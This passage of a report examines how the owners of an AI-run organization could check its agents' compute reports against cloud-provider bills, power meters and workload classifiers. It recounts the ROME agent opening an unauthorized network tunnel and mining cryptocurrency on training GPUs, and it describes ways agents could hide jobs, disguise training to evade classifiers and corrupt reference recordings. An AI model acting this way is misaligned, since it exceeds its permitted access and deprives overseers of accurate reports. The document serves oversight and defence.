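Going from 30 to 50 percent raises the total by about 10^25 FLOP, or 24 times the remainder at 40 percent. Even going from 40 to 41 percent adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the whole remainder. The true uncertainty can be wider than the table suggests. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as typical for training language models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the range across all kinds of AI work at under 1 percent to around 90 percent. They also mention that throughput in Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 percent with the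 time of day, which is nearly as large, in percentage terms, as the gap the checker is looking for.

The European Commission allows an even wider margin, accepting estimates of training compute that developers believe to be accurate within 30 percent. On a total of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, that allows an error about 14 times the remainder. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare an estimate based on hardware with one based on the model's design. They warn that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.

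Even careful authors can make large errors when they convert hours into FLOP. Heim and colleagues state that a training run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At 34 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak, that hardware would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26. The error does not weaken their argument, but it is more than 100 times the size of the remainder in the example.

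### When the hours match but the jobs do not

A perfect match in hours would show only that the report covers all the time this provider supplied. It would not reveal accounts at other providers. It also would not confirm how the organization divided the time, because only the report gives the split between training, agents and experiments. An agent could hide a job by listing its hours under the training run, and the totals would still agree.

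Compute accounting is meant to limit this kind of concealment. Heim and colleagues used the term for estimating how much compute a customer consumed. Baker and colleagues, who write about agreements between states, add a second step: the checker works out how much of that compute the declared uses can explain. One of their methods asks how many hours a declared job should have needed:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per GPU-hour × utilization)

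The organization can calculate the FLOP it declares from the model's design, without measuring any hardware. For some dense large language models, which use all their parameters at every step, the Commission's guidelines approximate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Each parameter takes six operations per token, two for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. If the organization declares such a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 10^25 FLOP.

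An H100 can perform at most 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour. At 40 percent utilization, the training run needs the 7.0 million GPU-hours that the organization reported, but at 50 percent it needs only 5.6 million. If the agents had reached 50 percent without reporting it, they could have claimed 7.0 million hours and used the other 1.4 million for something else. Those 1.4 million hours are equivalent to more than 1,900 chips running all month, and are nearly five times the remainder found by comparing hours.

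Baker and colleagues propose that the checker assume a high utilization, so that an organization can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than it admits. In the example, an honest organization that ran at 40 percent would then have 1.4 million GPU-hours it could not account for. To reduce such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilization on what similar jobs have achieved on similar clusters, and helping the organization reach that level. Utilization of around 50 percent is already common in training, so the checker would have good reason to ask why this run reached only 40 percent.

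#### Recomputation

The same calculation becomes harder if the checker has a measurement of the operations the chips performed. In training, the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a training run as 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. These numbers are illustrative, and the second is rather high. Repeating the entire forward pass once adds two operations to every six, which would bring the total to about 1.3 × 10^25.

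The developer in this example may be following the rules, since the Commission's guidelines let developers leave recomputation out of their totals. But the checker sees 5 × 10^24 operations that the declaration does not account for, and a hidden job of the same size would produce the same figures. That gap is about 12 times the unexplained remainder in the running example.

Baker and colleagues propose capping the ratio of performed operations to declared ones. The strictest cap would ban recomputation and so make training much less efficient. This is less of a problem for an organization whose agents mostly run finished models, because that work involves no recomputation by default. Recomputation also does not affect the comparison of hours, since the repeated calculations take place within the hours the organization books to the job.

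#### Running part of the job again

These calculations assume that the declared training run took place. An agent could describe a plausible model, calculate the FLOP it would have needed and use the hours for something else. Scher and Thiergart describe a more direct test. The developer saves copies of the model at different points in its training, along with the data and settings. The checker then repeats a few short stretches of the training and checks whether the results match the saved copies.

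Between rival states, this would require a data center that both sides trust with their secrets. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method needed one to five years of development. It would be easier for the directors of an AI-run organization, who are entitled to see its code and models. Their checker could also time the repeated stretches. In the example, the reported hours imply about 420 GPU-hours per billion tokens. If the checker needed only 340 on the same kind of hardware, the report would probably overstate the length of the run. This would not be conclusive, because large clusters lose time to communication and breakdowns that a short test on fewer machines may avoid.

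### Power as a third record

A power meter provides evidence that does not depend on the organization's logs or the provider's billing software. It is most useful for checking hours when the chips were supposedly idle. The report in the example lists 500,000 idle GPU-hours, and the outage log accounts for another 200,000. Busy chips draw far more power than idle ones, so a meter on each server could show whether the machines were idle during those hours. Baker and colleagues suggest using such meters to count active chip-hours directly. The count would be most useful for reserved capacity, because the bill for that capacity does not vary with use.

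A single meter for the whole building would be much less useful. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the 417 unexplained chips would use at most 0.3 megawatts, against 14 megawatts for all 20,000. Changes in cooling or in the declared work could easily hide a difference of that size. A building meter might still show whether more electricity enters the site than the listed machines can use. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) suggests combining meters inside a facility with figures from the power grid for this purpose, but leaves the idea to future work.

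China already uses meters to support self-reporting on a national scale. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), data-center operators there report their computing capacity every quarter. Officials randomly inspect at least a tenth of the machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters. These statistics cover how much capacity exists, not how much customers use, so they would not answer the question in the example.

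#### Why power does not give a count of operations

The energy that a chip needs for one operation varies too much for a checker to read FLOP off a power meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on A100 chips and found a 25-fold range between the cheapest and the most expensive operations. The number format made most of the difference, and the values in the calculation also mattered. A meter gives only the sum of three quantities:

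total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

An organization could therefore run its declared work in a way that uses less energy than the checker expects, and use the saved energy for a hidden job. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work could go undetected, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The share can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. Each row in the table below adds a condition to those in the rows above it. The last column applies the shares to the 14.4 million GPU-hours in the example.

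| What the checker knows or assumes | Most hidden work that power readings cannot exclude | Full-speed GPU-hours in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, the amount of declared work and its number format | 1.16 | 16.7 million |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from running it again at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 4.9 million |
| The hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads in the tests | 0.071 | 1.0 million |
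| The chips were warm and in use throughout | 0.059 | 0.85 million |

Even under the strictest conditions, the share is nearly three times the 2.1 percent that remains unexplained in the example. Checkers may not be able to get the share that low in practice, because they have no ready way to observe the clock speed. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work barely helps, and the share stays at about 1.

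Kimpson and colleagues present these figures as worst cases, and it may not be possible to hide that much. In a test, they hid computing equal to 41% of a machine's capacity without raising total energy above what honest work could explain. They measured single A100s using the chip's own energy counter, so the conversion to a cluster of 20,000 H100s is only a rough guide. They also considered only the total energy over a period, not how power varied within it.

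#### Comparing the pattern of power use

The pattern of a chip's activity over time can reveal hidden jobs that a comparison of hours cannot. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports an experiment with a sensor that measured the electric current flowing into a GPU. The researchers recorded the current during declared work, then looked for departures from those recordings. In one of the five disguises they tested, forbidden training alternated with declared work on the same chip, and the monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

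The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in the example had the same rate, they would produce about 1.6 million false alarms in June. A large cluster would need a far lower rate, or a way to combine signals from many chips before anyone investigates.

The method also depends on honest reference recordings. If the operator left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. If the operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. In an AI-run organization, the agents would normally start the jobs for the recording, so they could corrupt it. For power measurements of this kind, Scher and Thiergart suggest having an inspector read the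 code while the meter is recording, and again whenever the usual work changes substantially.

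## What the records reveal about the purpose of the computing

A provider's usage file lists the type of machine, the number of hours and the price, but not what the computing was for. Unlike a bank statement, it doesn't name a payee whom an auditor could ask about a doubtful entry, because the organization used the computing itself. So in the June example, only the agents' report could divide the 14.4 million GPU-hours between different kinds of work.

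Workload classification can supply some of the missing information about what the computing was for. The provider, or someone with access to its telemetry, infers the kind of job from outward technical traces without reading the customer's code or data. The main kinds are training, in which a model learns from data; serving (also called "inference"), in which a finished model answers requests; and non-AI work, such as graphics or scientific simulation, which can run on the same chips.

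### How training differs from serving

Billing records give a first clue to what the computing is for. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators joined by a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be training a large model. The number of accelerators and the length of the rental show whether the customer had enough capacity for a training run of a given size. But the same cluster could serve a model to millions of users, so the checker needs telemetry to tell training from serving.

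The differences come from how the work is organized. A large training run is a single calculation spread over all the chips. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange results before the next step begins. A company that serves a model usually runs many separate copies, each of which handles its own requests.

The training column below follows Heim and colleagues, except for the once-a-second rhythm, which comes from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

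| Trace | Training a large model | Serving a model | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Up to tens of thousands on one job | A few chips per copy, with many copies | One copy can answer a request without help from the others |
| Load over hours | Steady | Rises and falls with demand | A training job has its data in advance |
| Load over seconds | Dips about once a second | Irregular | Training chips pause together to exchange results, while requests start and finish at different times |
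| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in repeating patterns | Light between copies | Only training has to combine results from every chip |
| Traffic to the internet | Little | Constant | Requests come in from users and answers go out |

Several of these differences show up in power draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3 percent of the power capacity spare and serving left about 21 percent. Training left less because its chips reached their peak power draw together. Training also uses more energy than serving for the same amount of text, because serving needs only the forward pass.

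Non-AI work is harder to describe because it varies more. Ansari mentions one possible sign of AI work, the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result, since AI models rely heavily on that operation. Ansari warns that power draw alone is not enough to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling.

Some of these contrasts may be weaker in an AI-run organization. Agents that work around the clock on internal files could produce a steady load with little internet traffic, which would make serving look more like training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, makes training look more like serving, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at the tasks, and serving uses the same calculation.

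### Experiments on classifying jobs

The best-known early evidence comes from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which researchers released in 2022. It contains measurements from inside the machines for more than 3,000 jobs that ran on accelerators. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on these data distinguished AI jobs across ten neural network architectures with 95 percent accuracy. Ansari describes the same result as identifying AI training, which is a different task. A classifier that can tell one architecture from another may still be unable to tell whether a model is learning or answering requests. A checker most needs to make that second distinction, and the 95 percent figure is weak evidence that classifiers can do it.

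Heim and colleagues also cite classifiers, some using only power draw, that reached similar accuracy on other high-performance computing jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* notes that those power studies assumed the operator was not trying to hide anything.

Heim and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that such results would hold in large commercial clusters. The researchers who got those results had mostly run the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than customers' would be. They had also used few hardware configurations and scales. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a false alarm led the provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues added that classification becomes harder when a customer disguises a job.

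In April 2026, Ansari wrote that accuracy under deliberate evasion had "not been systematically tested". Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centers. Once a second, they recorded nine standard readings, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. Their classifier used these readings to classify each job as training or not.

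The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time across all the runs. It caught 98.9 percent of training and raised false alarms on 3.06 percent of other work. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and tested on that model, accuracy was at least 99.4 percent, which partly answers the concern about hardware variety.

The disguised jobs were a harder test. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. A classifier that had learned only from ordinary jobs missed some disguises completely. One that had also learned from other disguises detected an average of 95.2 percent of the training hidden by a family it had not seen. That average excludes the hardest cases, in which the person disguising the job had studied the classifier's inner workings. In those cases, the classifier detected between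 43 and 87 percent.

Those hardest cases may matter more than they seem to, because Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier publicly. If a provider used the released version unchanged, any customer could study it. A provider would do better to retrain the classifier on its own data and keep the retrained version private.

Two of the earlier doubts largely remain after this study. Rahman and Tajdari also ran the jobs themselves, and their largest machines had eight accelerators, whereas a commercial cluster may have thousands. Larger scale could make detection easier, since they detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips at once. But their breakdown of the training runs has no category for reinforcement learning, which companies often use to train agents.

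Later work suggests that disguising training can slow it considerably. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe on a GPU's power cable and separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Their recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads on a single H200. Training stood out most because of the step in which a model updates its parameters. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. One of them cut detection to between 48 and 88 percent, but adding a second check raised it to at least 98 percent.

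Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a whole-building power meter could detect training from the regular cycle in its power use. On simulated power data, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter must take at least two readings a second, so a provider's log of one-minute power averages could not be used. Other loads with a similar cycle can also cause false alarms.

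In the simulation, the main training run accounted for 90 percent of the peak power used for computing. Smaller training jobs ran in the background whether or not the main run was present, and Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that these jobs would rarely trigger it. The method is therefore suited to finding a run that uses most of a building's power. An unauthorized project that used 2 percent of an AI-run organization's chips would probably be mistaken for a background job.

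### Why an accurate classifier still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose an AI-run organization reports 10,000 jobs in a month, all as serving, but 10 of them are training runs. A classifier examines every job and mislabels 5 percent of the serving jobs as training and 5 percent of the training runs as serving.

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
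| Serving, as declared | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

The classifier finds 9 or 10 of the hidden runs but also flags about 500 innocent jobs, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags are correct. If each flag took half an hour to check, one person would need more than six working weeks to get through the month's flags.

Most flags would be false alarms because hidden training is rare, not because the classifier is poor. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, 97 percent of the jobs that the classifier flagged as training were training, but so were more than 60 percent of all the runs. With the same error rates, the 10,000 jobs in the example would produce about 306 false alarms and 10 real cases, so about 3 percent of the flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

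A checker can raise the threshold for a flag, which reduces false alarms but misses more hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which would not want to accuse its customers wrongly.

Testing the flagged jobs again would help only if the errors were independent. In that case, a second test with the same error rates would leave about 25 falsely flagged jobs and nine real training jobs. But the same classifier would probably repeat its mistakes, because a job that resembles training once is likely to resemble it again. The second test should therefore use a different trace, such as network traffic if the first used power.

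Longer observation can also help. The most effective disguise Kimpson and colleagues tried hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, their method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. That false-alarm rate would be low enough for the example, but it comes from simulated data and from runs that take up most of a building.

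Heim and colleagues recommend filtering jobs by size before classifying them. A regulator interested only in the largest training runs can ignore almost every job on a provider's machines, which leaves few innocent jobs that could be flagged by mistake. They also suggest asking customers to declare what they intend to run, checking those declarations with a classifier, and investigating further when the classifier's result is uncertain. The directors of an AI-run organization can use the declarations, but a size filter could remove the small jobs they most want to find. They could instead investigate the flagged jobs in descending order of GPU-hours, so that any jobs they don't reach are those that used the least computing.

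### The ROME incident

In one known case, an outside record led people to unauthorized computing by an AI agent. A team at Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train a model called ROME to carry out programming tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, says the team met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The flagged activity included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

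The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured firewall or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its own telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code, and the team could see from the model's logs that the model had started the actions behind it.

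The agent had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic. It had also used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which took capacity away from training. None of its tasks had called for either action.

The firewall's record showed which servers were involved, when the traffic occurred and what it resembled, but not whether an intruder, an employee or the model had caused it. The team needed its own logs to connect the traffic to the agent, and the task instructions to show that nobody had asked for it. In an AI-run organization whose agents could edit those logs, the alerts might have remained an unexplained security incident.

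A bill would have been much less useful. The GPUs were already assigned to training, so mining on them would not have added any GPU-hours at the time. It could have raised costs later by making the training take longer, but the extra hours would have looked like more training. The network records were more like a bank statement because they showed where the traffic went, which is the nearest equivalent to a payee.

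ROME is an imperfect example of an independent check because Alibaba Cloud and the team that trained the model belong to the same corporate group. Still, the firewall was separate from the training system, and that was enough to produce the first warning.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Companies also make public claims about what their computing is for. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this effort. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

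Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew later summarized a New Yorker investigation, which reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

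A compute provider could have supplied some of the evidence for checking OpenAI's pledge. Its contracts would show how much capacity OpenAI had secured from it by July 2023. If the team had its own cloud account, the usage file would show how many hours the account used and how old its chips were.

No total from a provider could have shown how much of the computing was alignment work. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. Such experiments involve training and running models, and a provider could not use telemetry to tell them apart from product development. An account labeled "alignment" would be no better evidence than any other customer tag, and a company that wanted to meet its target could move other projects into the account.

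The pledge was also ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. The reported 1 to 2 percent falls far short of the first two readings but fits the third. Even exact figures for the first year could not have shown whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge until someone decided which reading was correct.

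More recently, OpenAI said that it had paused some frontier training and that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If OpenAI specified which runs it had paused, providers' telemetry could show whether large training jobs stopped on the relevant dates. The monitoring figure would be much harder to check, because if the monitoring consists of AI models reading other models' output, it would look like any other serving.

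### Which statements the records can test

A provider's records are most useful for checking statements about the scale and timing of computing. They give less certain evidence about the kind of job and almost none about the project it belonged to. An AI-run organization might make the statements below to its directors.

| Statement | What the provider's records can show | What remains uncertain |
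|---|---|---|
| "We used 14.4 million GPU-hours in June." | The hours that this provider supplied | Hours from other providers or the organization's own hardware |
| "The training run ended on 15 June." | Whether a large job with the traces of training stopped that day | Whether smaller or disguised training continued |
| "These servers only ran finished models." | How closely the activity resembled serving | Whether a flag is a false alarm, or reinforcement learning passed as serving |
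| "A third of our agents' work was customer support." | At most, the total hours spent on serving | How the agents divided those hours |
| "We trained the model only on licensed data." | Nothing without access to the code and data | Everything in the statement |
| "The agents worked only on what you approved." | Occasional warning signs, such as traffic to an unexpected address | What the agents were trying to achieve |

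The statement about customer support is a serious difficulty for an AI-run organization, because most of its agents' work is serving. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). A classifier would put an agent that fixes software in the same category as one that writes a misleading report. Most of the research has tried to distinguish training from serving, which does not help the directors tell those two agents apart.

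To learn more than the records show, a checker needs to see the code and data or, if confidential computing matures, use it to get proof of specific facts about them. Even that may not be enough because, as Baker and colleagues point out about international agreements, a checker can confirm that a developer followed a technical rule without knowing whether the rule achieves its purpose.

The same problem arises inside an AI-run organization. Suppose the directors approve a project to improve the software that schedules jobs. An agent trains a small model to do this, stays within the approved hours, and reports the job accurately. But the finished model gives priority to the agent's own tasks. The provider's records would match the agent's report, and the directors would discover the favoritism only by testing the scheduler or by reading the agent's instructions and code.

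## Whether the provider can be relied on

Every comparison between an organization's report and a provider's record depends on the provider's figures being right. There is good reason to trust the figures for billed quantities, because a provider loses revenue if it records too few hours, and a customer charged for too many can dispute the invoice or go elsewhere. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 300,000 unexplained hours in the June example are worth $600,000, enough for either side to look for a mistake.

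In an AI-run organization, the customer is a weak check on overcharging, because agents probably examine the bills. But owners who suspect hidden work are worried about hours missing from the record, and the provider has its own reason to prevent that, even if the customer's agents are dishonest, because it loses revenue on hours it doesn't bill. To keep hours off the bill, the agents would have to bribe someone at the provider, and the bribe would probably show up in the organization's bank account.

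### Where opposed interests stop working

The provider and the customer check each other only on what the provider charges for. In 2014, Amazon did not charge for traffic sent over private addresses between machines in the same zone, according to *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, a study of cloud billing by Jellinek, Zhai and colleagues. Traffic between machines is one of the better signs of a training run, but if it is free, neither side loses money when the count is wrong. The same is true of activity logs and readings of how hard the chips worked, so an error in those could last for years without a complaint.

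A flat fee removes the provider's conflict of interest even in recording hours of use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to its AI supercomputers, SiliconANGLE reported. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes the deal as a capacity contract that runs through May 2029 unless either side ends it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX earns the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so the fee gives it no reason to measure the difference accurately.

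Contracts with a minimum spend have a similar effect. Anthropic has to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage", according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. A provider that failed to record some hours would still collect the same sum if the customer's total stayed below the minimum. Missing hours would cost the provider money only above the minimum.

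The opposed interests of provider and customer also fail as a safeguard when both gain from silence. Suppose a law requires extra safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. A developer that exceeds that amount without reporting it saves the cost of the tests, and its provider keeps a customer that might otherwise have delayed its next rental. Neither has to cheat the other, so the bill can be accurate, and they can hide the training run by keeping the bill from the regulator.

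### Providers that own part of their customers

A provider has more to gain from silence if it owns shares in the customer. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was happening at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. The financial ties are now very large. Microsoft's figures below come from om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) and the company's call with investors. Nvidia's come from Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026).

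| Supplier | Financial stake | Business with AI customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in March 2026, counting convertible holdings as shares | $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total; in October 2025, OpenAI contracted for an additional $250 billion of cloud services | om.co; Bishop; Microsoft |
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic, worth about $161 billion at the offer price in November 2026 | At least $110 billion from Anthropic over ten years | Lichtenberg |
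| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic, worth about $147 billion | At least $121.3 billion from Anthropic over about seven years | Lichtenberg |
| Nvidia | Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, among others; it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in nine months | Chip sales, and $32 billion of future commitments to small GPU clouds | Osmonbekov |

Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the compute commitments in the October version of the filing at roughly $800 billion. Some suppliers are also lenders. Notes worth $42 billion from Broadcom, a chip company, help pay Anthropic's chip rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's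 $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or mitigate. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which limits their influence over Anthropic but not their interest in its share price. A fall of 1 percent from the offer price would cost Amazon about $1.6 billion on paper, more than 2,600 times the $600,000 that a provider would lose by overlooking the hours in the June example.

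These figures show a motive but are not evidence that any provider has falsified a record. The motive's effect depends on who is being deceived. A provider that holds shares in an organization has a reason to speak up if agents hide work from the organization's owners, because it is one of them. But if the owners and agents together mislead a regulator, the provider shares in the gain. Competition can also bias a provider against its customer. Amazon, Google and SpaceX all sell models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help their own products.

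A checker could also compare a GPU cloud's list of machines with the number of accelerators the chip vendor sold to it. But the vendor is not always disinterested either. Nvidia helps to finance some GPU clouds and agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic stock at the IPO, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

### The comparison with auditors

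Financial auditors are not allowed to have ties like these. Under Regulation S-X, a set of rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an accounting firm is not independent if the firm or anyone on the audit team owns shares in the client. The rules also forbid most loans and business relationships between the firm and the client. Under these rules, Amazon could not audit Anthropic if it owned any Anthropic shares.

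A provider, however, is more like the bank than the auditor. Banks lend to the companies whose balances they confirm, and auditors accept the banks' replies after considering possible bias. Applying the auditors' rule to providers would disqualify Microsoft as a source on OpenAI, and Amazon and Google as sources on Anthropic, although they hold the records that a checker most needs. It would be more practical to accept records from a provider that has a stake in the customer, but require support for them from someone who has none. Most small AI-run organizations would not face this problem, since a cloud company is unlikely to own shares in a firm that rents 64 chips.

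### Reputation, liability and the provider's own audit

Providers also have strong reasons to keep honest records. A cloud company bills customers by its own meters, and proof that it had falsified one customer's usage records would give all the others grounds to question their bills. A false reply to an auditor can lead to prison, as it did for the trustee in the Wirecard case. A listed provider must have its accounts audited, and where its revenue depends on usage, the auditors have to consider the systems that turn usage into invoices.

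All this works best against forgery. It does less about silence, because a provider that never volunteers a discrepancy has told no lie.

The audit of a provider's accounts is also too coarse to catch errors in one customer's record. If $10 billion was about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter, the total was roughly $90 billion. An error of $600,000 would be less than 0.001 percent of that, and an auditor would have no reason to search for it. If the customer pays a flat fee, a wrong count of busy hours would not change the revenue.

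Public filings can at least show that a large contract exists. Cape Fear Advisors traced several of Anthropic's obligations through its suppliers' filings, including the SpaceX contract. But Anthropic's deal with the GPU cloud CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, appeared in a CoreWeave press release and not in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

### How accurately providers measure

An honest provider can still miscount a customer's usage. Jellinek and colleagues checked for such errors in 2014 on Amazon's EC2, Google Compute Engine and Rackspace. They rented machines, moved data and created storage drives, then compared their own measurements with the bills. In one test, they ran 272 Amazon machines for about an hour each, using 19 accounts.

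| What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Delay before usage appeared on a bill | On average 6.4 hours in Amazon's web console, 21.5 hours at Rackspace and 2.2 days at Google, where the longest delay was 9.1 days |
| Computing time | Some Amazon machines that received a stop command within 20 seconds of launch ran for nearly two minutes free of charge |
| Network traffic | Amazon billed for 3.4% less than the researchers measured, on average |
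| Storage | Rackspace charged 36.3% too much for a drive because a deletion could hang while the charges continued |
| Agreement between reports | Two short runs were missing from Amazon's report of charges by customer tag, although every other Amazon bill included them |

These results are fairly reassuring for a checker who wants to count hours. If all 2,500 servers in the June example had received the free two minutes once, the bill would have missed about 650 GPU-hours, against a remainder of 300,000. Exploiting the fault would have been difficult, because Amazon sometimes charged a full hour for the same brief run. The delays matter more in practice, because a checker who downloads the file on the last day of the month may find a gap that disappears a week later.

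The study is old, and its percentages are a poor guide to bills in 2026. It covered small general-purpose machines, not accelerators, and Amazon then charged by the whole hour, whereas it now bills many machines by the second. But Jellinek and colleagues also identified a cause that a software fix would not remove: customers mostly can't observe the events that produce a charge, because those events happen inside the provider's systems. Even the moment when a machine "starts" was ambiguous, since the request, the provider's "running" status and the first activity of the operating system came at different times. The researchers proposed that providers publish their own start and stop times and state how up to date each figure is.

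#### Proving usage to the customer

Research on verifiable resource accounting aims to make a provider's measurements provable. Jellinek and colleagues describe it as using trusted computing mechanisms to prove resource use down to the processor cycles a job consumed. The general method is to place a small, protected component beneath the provider's ordinary software, where it counts what each customer receives and signs the result. A customer can then verify the signature without trusting the rest of the provider's system.

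The researchers mainly worried about a provider that overcharges. The same signed count could also help an owner who worries about missing hours, if every machine had such a component and the owner knew how many machines there were. The provider would still physically hold the hardware, so a determined provider might tamper with the component.

#### Counting tokens

An AI-run organization may buy a model's output, usually at a price per token, instead of renting chips. The seller's token count is then the outside record. That count can be harder to verify than hours of chip rental, because many models produce reasoning text that the seller charges for but does not show in full.

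*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) argues that charging per token gives sellers an incentive to report too many tokens. The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way, and a customer who sees only the text cannot prove which division the model produced. The paper proposes charging per character instead, since anyone can count characters. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside auditor check the model's hidden reasoning using cryptographic fingerprints of the tokens. Both papers are about how sellers could overcharge, and neither reports a seller caught doing so.

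Inflated counts could make an honest organization look as if it had under-reported, though they would not help an organization conceal work. A checker who finds more tokens on the bill than in the agents' logs should consider whether the seller overcounted.

### What audit reports on providers cover

Cloud companies hire accounting firms to examine their controls and share the results with customers in System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls that could affect the customers' own financial statements. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely, accurately and on time). Either report can be Type 1, which assesses the design of the controls on a single date, or Type 2, which also tests how they worked over a period of months.

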